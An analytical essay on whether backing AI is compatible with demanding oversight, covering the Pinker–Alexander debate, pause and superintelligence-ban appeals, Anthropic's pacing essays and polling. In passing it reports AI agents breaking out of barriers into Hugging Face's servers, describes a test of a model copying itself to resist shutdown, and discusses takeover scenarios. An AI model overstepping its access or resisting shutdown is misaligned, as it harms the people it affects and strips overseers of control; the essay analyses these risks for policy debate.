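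Critics are right that nobody has measured the probability of human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but no comparable record exists for extinction. Hubinger's 10% summarizes his opinion. Shendruk misreports "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how these estimates change when people repeat them.

However, the lack of data doesn't make the probability of extinction zero, and a critic who calls an estimate of 10% baseless has no better basis for 0.01%. Most proposed tests also don't depend on this estimate. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and a regulator can test whether the next model could do the same without taking a position on extinction.

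Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, makes the more moderate complaint that blind belief in the extinction warnings leads people to miss real risks such as economic and social upheaval. The complaint is older than the current alarm. Researchers in AI ethics, which broadly deals with harms such as biased software, have often accused AI safety of taking attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that he had until recently thought the two fields were more or less the same, but had since learned that they "despise each other".

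Attention is limited, so the accusation could be true. But the coalition behind the RAISE Act included both groups worried about chatbots in schools and groups worried about catastrophe, and an incident report can serve both. Albergotti thinks that talk of extinction crowds out other harms, while Ng makes the reverse complaint, that campaigners gave up on extinction and turned to other harms because those frighten people more. Both critics could be right about different groups at different times, but neither shows that the harms are imaginary.

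### Pinker and Alexander

The best debate about whether the danger from AI is real was between Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written several books about human progress and clearly doesn't dislike technology.

Steven Pinker has doubted stories of AI catastrophe for years. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he complains that people who spread fear of AI perform a "two-step" in which they imagine an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards, then announce that it must have safeguards. His example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns people into paperclips. He argues that no one would build a machine with only one goal, since even his food processor has a safety guard. In a passage that appeared in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023),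 he added that the arguments for an AI catastrophe start from a couple of assumptions and pile one dubious step on another.

Critics are right to warn about long arguments. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each has a 70% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Being certain of doom would be unreasonable on those odds, but a 17% chance of human extinction would still justify a great deal of testing.

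On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate and complained that Pinker had been calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thinks formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever calling him names. But he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, and asked Alexander to keep attacks on ideas separate from attacks on people.

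Pinker argued that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow without limit until it becomes "perfect omniscience". In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replied on October 6, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his case does not require unlimited intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability.

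Alexander also went through Pinker's record. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander answered the objection that intelligence isn't a single thing by saying that mental abilities tend to rise together in humans, other primates and rats. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets, often without special training.

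Alexander has the better argument about progress, and Pinker's doubts about what models would learn to do now look mistaken. But Pinker is right that experiments take time. A model that is better than any biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, so greater intelligence may improve test scores faster than it increases power. How much protection this delay gives depends on the task. Developing a new weapon in a laboratory takes time and materials, whereas a model that attacks software can try thousands of variations in an afternoon and see at once which of them work. Greater intelligence also doesn't by itself mean that a machine will aim to harm people or be able to. That claim needs separate arguments about the machine's goals and how much control people will give it.

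Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a scenario from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander helped write. In one ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then finds people in its way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

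Pinker's remarks from 2019 already explain what the essay's subtitle calls "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Safety is part of engineering, like the guard on a food processor, and people who want a machine to be useful also want it to be safe. Doom is a forecast that a superintelligent machine will escape every safeguard and wipe people out. Someone can demand safety and still laugh at the forecast of doom, as Pinker does. Robbins mentions that his safeguards include liability and payment for harm.

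Critics who call every safety advocate a doomer assume that people want oversight because they believe in doom. Pinker doesn't believe in doom but still wants safeguards. This matters more than whether he is right about extinction when asking if someone can support AI and also demand oversight.

Safety is harder to distinguish from doom when the subject is a particular test. Suppose an evaluator checks whether a model will copy itself to another company's servers when its developer tries to switch it off. Pinker could call that routine quality control, while Alexander would see it as an early warning of the catastrophe he expects. Both could want the test, and a long series of good results should make Alexander less worried, while a bad one should worry Pinker. The distinction is harmful only if someone uses it to dismiss inconvenient tests as "doom".

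Pinker's food processor example also has a weakness, because a food processor's designers know where the blade is. OpenAI had put barriers around the agents that got into Hugging Face, but the barriers failed because the agents did something their developers hadn't planned for. So it isn't enough to say that nobody would leave out the obvious safeguards. Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether engineers will find the less obvious ones in time. In Robbins's summary, Alexander thinks a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended and that people will hand power over to it, while Pinker thinks a machine's need for chips and electricity made by people is a kind of insurance.

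Robbins, jokingly scoring the fight between Alexander and Pinker, says both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. The claim about a ban oversimplifies Alexander's view. In the same satire, Robbins writes that Alexander sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Alexander would plainly prefer the first. Pinker continued the argument on Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

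### Labels that advocates use

Safety advocates can be unfair too. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and accused him of spreading every "dirty attack he can think of". Pinker had been dismissive, and Alexander had reason to be annoyed by remarks he says Pinker made or repeated. But Pinker mainly claims that intelligence has limits and that the catastrophe stories are far-fetched, and he could be wrong about both without being dishonorable.

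Mowshowitz goes further and calls it "deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of the results, to build something that might kill everyone. He argues for this at length. Applied to people, though, the label covers engineers who took the job because they thought their work would make the disaster less likely. They may be mistaken, but calling them evil makes it harder to find out whether they are.

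"Accelerationist", like "doomer", often groups together people with different views. Ng wants limits on harmful applications and Pinker wants safeguards, yet both can be listed with people who would let the industry do as it likes. Johnston's search similarly grouped a defence of liability law with attacks on a "cult".

Alexander also makes the same argument he set out to refute. After listing Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, he adds in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, "runs a $3 billion AI company" and isn't worried. He implies that money explains LeCun's calm. But LeCun was dismissing these warnings years before he had that company. Amodei, likewise, was giving them years before he had his company, and if that clears him of inventing a danger for profit, LeCun's early record clears him of denying one for profit.

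## Pauses, bans and work at a frontier lab as test cases

A person who wants tests before release can welcome a model once it passes. Supporting AI and also demanding limits on it is harder for people who want to stop a whole line of research, and for people who help build AI while warning that it may kill everyone. Critics call the first group Luddites and the second hypocrites.

### What four appeals would stop

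The signatories of the March 2023 letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signatories also wanted independent regulators (*Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*). They wrote that they were not asking for a pause in AI development in general. No major lab stopped. Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company four months later, so a signature on such a letter is weak evidence of what someone will do.

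The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has a narrower target and no end date. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, soon reported more than 29,000 signatures, including those of Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

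In March 2026, faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners published a longer list of demands, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which Hardin (2026) announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The declaration contrasts a "race to replace" people with a path on which controllable AI tools make them healthier and more prosperous. It repeats the ban on superintelligence almost word for word. It also demands that operators be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and that nobody design AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The clause on self-improvement has attracted less attention than the ban, but it could affect companies much sooner because they already use their models to help build new ones.

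The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for much less. They wanted Washington only to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The appeal launched with 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later reached 1,386. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

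Some people want tools for verifying a slowdown because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that any deliberate slowdown would have to be collective, so companies and countries would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement.

| Appeal | What it would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | at least six months |
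| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | development of superintelligence | until scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | development of superintelligence | until scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| The same declaration | AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | no end stated |
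| Staff appeal, July 2026 | nothing yet; it requests the means to slow automated AI development later | not stated |

### Banning one kind of AI

The Statement on Superintelligence opens with the hope that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Whether someone can share that hope and still support the ban depends on how much of the benefit they think requires superintelligence. AlphaFold, which won two of its makers at Google DeepMind a share of a Nobel Prize, is a specialized tool for predicting the shapes of proteins. Someone who expects most of the benefits to come from tools like that gives up little by supporting the ban.

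Someone who agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence could end ageing can support the ban without contradiction if they think the risk is high enough to justify the wait, which is the same comparison as for any other delay. They would only have to admit that supporting the ban means giving up a great deal.

Deciding what the ban covers is a bigger problem. Superintelligence is defined by what a finished system can do, and nobody can be sure before training which system will be the first to qualify. To be certain of preventing it, an official would have to stop any training run that might produce it, including some that would only produce better versions of the models people already use. Someone who signs the Statement while looking forward to the next version of their chatbot may therefore have asked the government to block it. The Statement sets no threshold, so how often this happened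 would depend on how cautious the official was.

The Statement's conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. Hinton and LeCun disagree completely about the danger, so it is hard to say what would count as broad scientific consensus. People who ask for a ban until there is consensus, but privately believe there never will be, are asking for a permanent ban. Still, unlike Sanders's bill for a permanent ban, the Statement says what would have to change to satisfy its supporters.

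Some of the people who want the longest delays started out as enthusiasts for the technology. Yudkowsky set up an institute in 2000 to build superintelligence and later decided that the danger had to be dealt with first. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose "AI 2027" forecast was one of the scenarios Pinker attacked, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as giving the world time to prepare, because the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence indefinitely. It is strange to call people anti-technology when they expect superintelligence in 2040 and want it to go well.

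### Asilomar and human cloning

Advocates of a pause often point to biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or genes from tumour-causing viruses might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

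These people supported genetic engineering. Berg won a Nobel Prize for his work on it. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists and their collaborators had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. The National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the danger appeared smaller than first feared.

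So supporters of a technology can pause part of it and resume it later. But Asilomar is much less useful for judging whether a pause in AI would work. Recombinant DNA research took place mostly in universities that relied on government grants, so the government could enforce the guidelines by withholding funds. Frontier AI companies compete for customers and investors, and a halt would cost them a great deal. The biologists also knew how to test whether a weakened bacterium could survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no test as dependable, as the failure of the barriers at OpenAI showed.

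Neither side can conclude as much from the halt's good outcome as it would like. The hazards of a gene in a bacterium are no evidence about the hazards of an AI agent, so even if the biologists' fears were exaggerated, as an accelerationist can say, it doesn't follow that fears about AI are too. The success of a seven-month halt also doesn't show that AI researchers could solve their safety problems in seven months.

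Berg's group also put off its own experiments before asking anyone else to do so. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government for tools and mostly went on working. Berg's group was prepared to give up more, but biologists could stop experiments in their own laboratories. An engineer at OpenAI doesn't have that control over a training run, which would continue even if they stopped going to work.

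Bans on human cloning are a closer match for the Statement on Superintelligence because they have no end date. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned cloning babies. Britain did so in 2001, but British law still lets licensed researchers clone embryos to study them, and animal cloning continues. Supporting such a ban doesn't make someone an opponent of biotechnology. The signatories of the 2023 letter cited human cloning as a technology that society had already held back.

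However, a country gives up little money and no military advantage by refusing to clone babies, so the ban has never faced the pressure that a ban on superintelligence would face from the first day. It is also much clearer what counts as a violation, since a doctor either implants a cloned embryo or doesn't.

A ban on cloning can also survive some violations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that babies had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, which broke a similar taboo. A court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not quickly follow his example. But if someone secretly built a superintelligence that escaped control, imprisoning them afterwards would not help.

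### The argument for taking part

Amodei has done more than most AI executives to explain why he builds something he considers so dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of disaster depends on the choices developers and societies make, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He therefore thinks a careful developer can lower the risk for everyone.

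Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and its good practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

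This reasoning can be consistent with a belief that AI may kill everyone. If other companies will build the technology anyway, a person deciding whether to join one can focus on how their own work would change the risk, and it could reduce the risk even when the total is alarming. But a company that joins the race also speeds it up. Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

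An invented example shows how these effects compete. Suppose a careless developer that reaches superintelligence first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 20% chance. If the careful developer enters the race, it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first.

| What happens | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 30% |
| It joins, and nothing else changes | 26.7% |
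| It joins, and the faster race adds 5 points to everyone's risk | 31.7% |
| The race speeds up in the same way, but careless rivals copy enough precautions to cut their own risk by 5 points | 28.3% |

With these numbers, one more careful company doesn't make up for the faster race. The company's entry reduces the risk only if rivals copy its precautions. Nobody has measured either effect, so two people with the same fears about AI can disagree about whether to work at Anthropic without either being a hypocrite.

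There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied the development of more powerful models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Amodei also mentions that a White House accord has advocated outside evaluators across the industry, a step Anthropic had already committed to. But rivals can also copy Anthropic when it weakens its commitments. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models.

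Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads other companies into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the first race doesn't make up for the second. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This is a good point, because if a company can set an example from second place, safety alone gives it little reason to compete for first. Amodei then has to rely more on his other reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do.

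Recruiting on a reputation for caution also has a drawback, because some of the talented people it attracts to a frontier lab will make the lab's models more powerful.

### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon made that kind of contribution. He was a 27-year-old specialist in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and had worked for a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

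Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon, who had spent three years making AI more capable, called the safety work inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such powerful systems. This second objection is an argument for oversight that would apply even if Anthropic's safety research were excellent.

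Two of his colleagues agreed with much of this in public and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system's goals reliably match what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger and Marks don't fit some critics' charge that safety-minded staff at AI companies want the race to stop but say nothing about it in public.

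On October 8 Bengio asked researchers at the frontier companies to leave. His open letter, *Bengio* (2026), is addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In it he admits that he spent years playing down the dangers of his own research because he loved it, and he thinks researchers at the companies may be making the same mistake. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

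He also rejects the claim that a particular company, or the United States, has to get there first because the others would be worse. He thinks neither country and none of the companies are ready to build AI safely. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio had complained that companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions".

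The people most likely to take Bengio's advice are those who care most about safety, which would leave the companies with people who care less. How much that matters depends on the job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who makes models more powerful. If Hubinger left, it would lose the head of its research on making them safe, though this would matter less for safety if Bengio is right that such research mostly helps the company sell the next model. A researcher deciding whether to follow the advice could ask whether the company publishes its safety research, so that others can use it, and whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch.

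Resigning may itself make it harder for a company to tell governments and the public that responsible people are in charge. Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The same posts from a junior employee who stayed would have had a much smaller audience. But resigning works best as a warning the first few times, and only for someone who has worked at such a company.

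Bengio overstates his case when he writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". That standard would forbid any research with even a tiny chance of disaster, and it is as absolute as Andreessen's claim that any slowing causes deaths. Bengio doesn't meet this standard himself. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is building AI meant to be safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He can't guarantee that this work will never contribute to a catastrophe. He seems to want researchers to build a different kind of AI, more slowly, for an organisation with no shareholders, so the label "anti-AI" fits him poorly.

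### The companies' replies

Neither company answered the Associated Press immediately after Coxon resigned. According to Nolan, their executives had tried to argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions more often. They concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model does misbehave. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the total damage is five times as large.

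Anthropic has also said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", conceding that they sometimes are. OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

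Amodei (2026) gave the fullest reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September. He wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

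He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

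Amodei still thinks that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter "made little sense". He argues that slowing down is only useful if researchers have something to study in the meantime, and that the models of that time were too weak to scheme or to act coherently on their own. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair criticism of the letter's timing, but its signatories also wanted the six months for writing rules and setting up regulators, which governments could have done whatever the models were like.

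### Six weeks and fourteen days

In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei lists what Anthropic has already done and calls for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a limit on how fast AI can improve itself and a way to control the overall pace of frontier development. As a first step, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one.

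Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no particular incident caused the delay. The company's current models stay on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought such costly steps deserved as much attention as the delay. Amodei's essay also commits Anthropic to a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

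Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports AI Futures Project modelling in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both can be right. The delay holds up one training run, but Anthropic's research goes on, so the run that begins in January can use whatever its staff have learned since November. Other companies haven't stopped. Six weeks may therefore cost Anthropic a good part of its lead and hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system. The estimate also leaves out Amodei's stated purpose for the delay. If better security stops a thief from copying the model's weights, the delay has done some good even though the model arrives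 only days later.

The waiting periods would matter more. Lifland estimated how long they would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The figures assume that companies keep to the waiting period as AI speeds up its own development.

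| Wait before a new model can help build the next | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The waits don't add up to a longer delay because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. These are forecasts from one group's model of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. But the proposal would have to be several times more effective than estimated to reach Amodei's own target.

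Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed this to 85. He wants the driver to stop. The analogy leaves out rival companies, Amodei's greatest worry. A lone driver can save everyone on board by stopping, but a company that stops alone leaves the public exposed to its rivals' models.

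Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to agree to slow down too. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he has just delayed a training run for safety reasons. The two disagree more about how long to wait and who must agree to it than about whether a supporter of AI may ever stop.

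Amodei also says that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The promise would be more credible if he said what would change his mind. Anthropic's head of alignment science already says that the company has no plan for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Anthropic can answer that it hasn't built superintelligence yet and still has time to find a plan. But outsiders can't check a condition that depends on what its chief executive believes. If Anthropic published what result would oblige it to stop, outsiders could check for that result, especially with evaluators inside the company.

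Amodei is closer to the campaigners on fully automated self-improvement than his remarks about pauses suggest. He writes that it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He would slow progress toward that kind of self-improvement with waiting periods that an agency could lengthen, while the Pro-Human AI Declaration would forbid developers to design systems for it.

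### Critics of both camps

Émile Torres thinks Amodei's side and the accelerationists are arguing within a single ideology. In a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres argued that accelerationists and many people in AI safety share a vision of a technological utopia spread across the stars, and differ mainly about how dangerous it is to pursue. That description fits Bostrom's 2003 argument about settling other galaxies, but not a union official who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration to protect people's jobs.

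Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a more practical argument in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle". Engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose because they know what it is supposed to do. Artificial general intelligence has no such defined purpose, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test it for safety, and that talk of building it safely helps companies avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead. They also trace the wish to build general AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

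The point about testing is a serious problem for anyone who hopes pre-deployment testing will make frontier models safe. No list of tests can cover everything people will do with a general-purpose model. But testers can still find out whether a model can break into a server or help someone make a virus, and a model that can do such things is dangerous whatever else it can do. The argument from eugenics is weaker as a guide to policy, because a warning can be right even if it is attached to an idea with an ugly history.

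Gebru and Torres would reject Amodei's proposal that careful companies build general AI under supervision. Their alternative still involves building AI, but for specific tasks such as reading hospital scans or improving weather forecasts.

Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, became known for defending net neutrality and encryption, so it is hardly hostile to the internet. In 2019 it began campaigning for a complete federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Evan Greer, one of its leaders, argued that the technology was too dangerous to regulate, and accused the industry's lobbyists of asking for light rules so that companies could keep selling it.

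The group fears police use of facial recognition that works exactly as its makers intended, so its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or on an AI system escaping control. Testing before release would help little, because a system that passes an accuracy test identifies protesters more reliably than one that fails. A safety test can show whether a product does what its developer promised, but people may also object to what the product is meant to do.

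## Whether the public and voters hold both positions

To show that people both support AI and want safety oversight, a survey must ask the same people about both. Gallup did this in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Another 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

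Most respondents must have held both views. 20% didn't choose rules and 21% didn't call an American lead important, so at least 59% did both. The two wishes may conflict if rivals don't slow down.

Wanting to lead is an imperfect measure of support for AI, because someone can dislike AI and still not want China to have the best of it. Trust is another imperfect measure, and only 31% of adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. Trust was much lower among people who wanted rules (30%) than among those who wanted speed (56%). But far more people wanted rules, so about 24% of all adults both trusted AI and wanted rules, while about 5% trusted it and wanted speed. By that calculation, roughly three-quarters of the people who trusted AI wanted rules even if they slowed development, so distrust alone doesn't seem to explain the demand for rules.

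Many people use AI without trusting it to be fair. Among users, 46% trusted it. In a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 68% considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, and that two-thirds supported programmes to teach workers AI skills on the job.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Respondents rated several goals separately, so they could give more than one a high priority. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is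 developing too fast*). At least three in five of the people who gave innovation a high priority must therefore have given human control one too. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to both questions. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

"Human control" is a broad phrase, and someone could want it without having an opinion about audits. Still, people who care about innovation do not see control as a threat to it.

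### How the question shapes the answer

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an equally lopsided result from a much less useful question. To support the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents chose between two statements. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies are held accountable for harm. In the second, AI develops quickly, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and those who had voted for Trump preferred it by 73% to 14%.

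Neither statement fits someone who wants both fast progress and companies held responsible for harm. Two hypothetical countries with 100 voters each show why this matters. In the first, 60 voters want rapid progress with strong oversight and 20 want slow progress with strong oversight. In the second, those numbers are 5 and 75. If everyone who wants rapid progress and strong oversight settles for the first statement, and ten people in each country choose the second, the poll result is 80 to 10 in both countries, even though Bores's position is common in the first and rare in the second.

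The first statement also attracts people for unrelated reasons. A parent worried about privacy would probably choose it without having thought about testing models for biological weapons. The institute, which campaigns for the Declaration, calls the result "a clear public mandate". Its narrower questions are better evidence of support for particular duties. 74% agreed that chatbots should undergo safety tests before release for risks such as suicidal thoughts, and 77% wanted independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. But respondents were agreeing with attractive statements that mentioned no drawbacks.

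Mentioning a drawback of caution changes poll results less than one might expect. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris survey in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, rather than go fast and accept mistakes. Support for going slowly ranged from 63% among millennials to 91% among baby boomers. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked only whether people put safety or innovation first. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, an early 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, offered a more specific choice between requiring safety measures and a government board's approval before release, and regulating only users, not developers.

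| Survey | What respondents chose between | Safety or rules | Speed or fewer rules | Unsure or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | two bundles of principles | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| *Trump and AI*, 2026 | safety or innovation | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | rules even if AI develops more slowly, or speed even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
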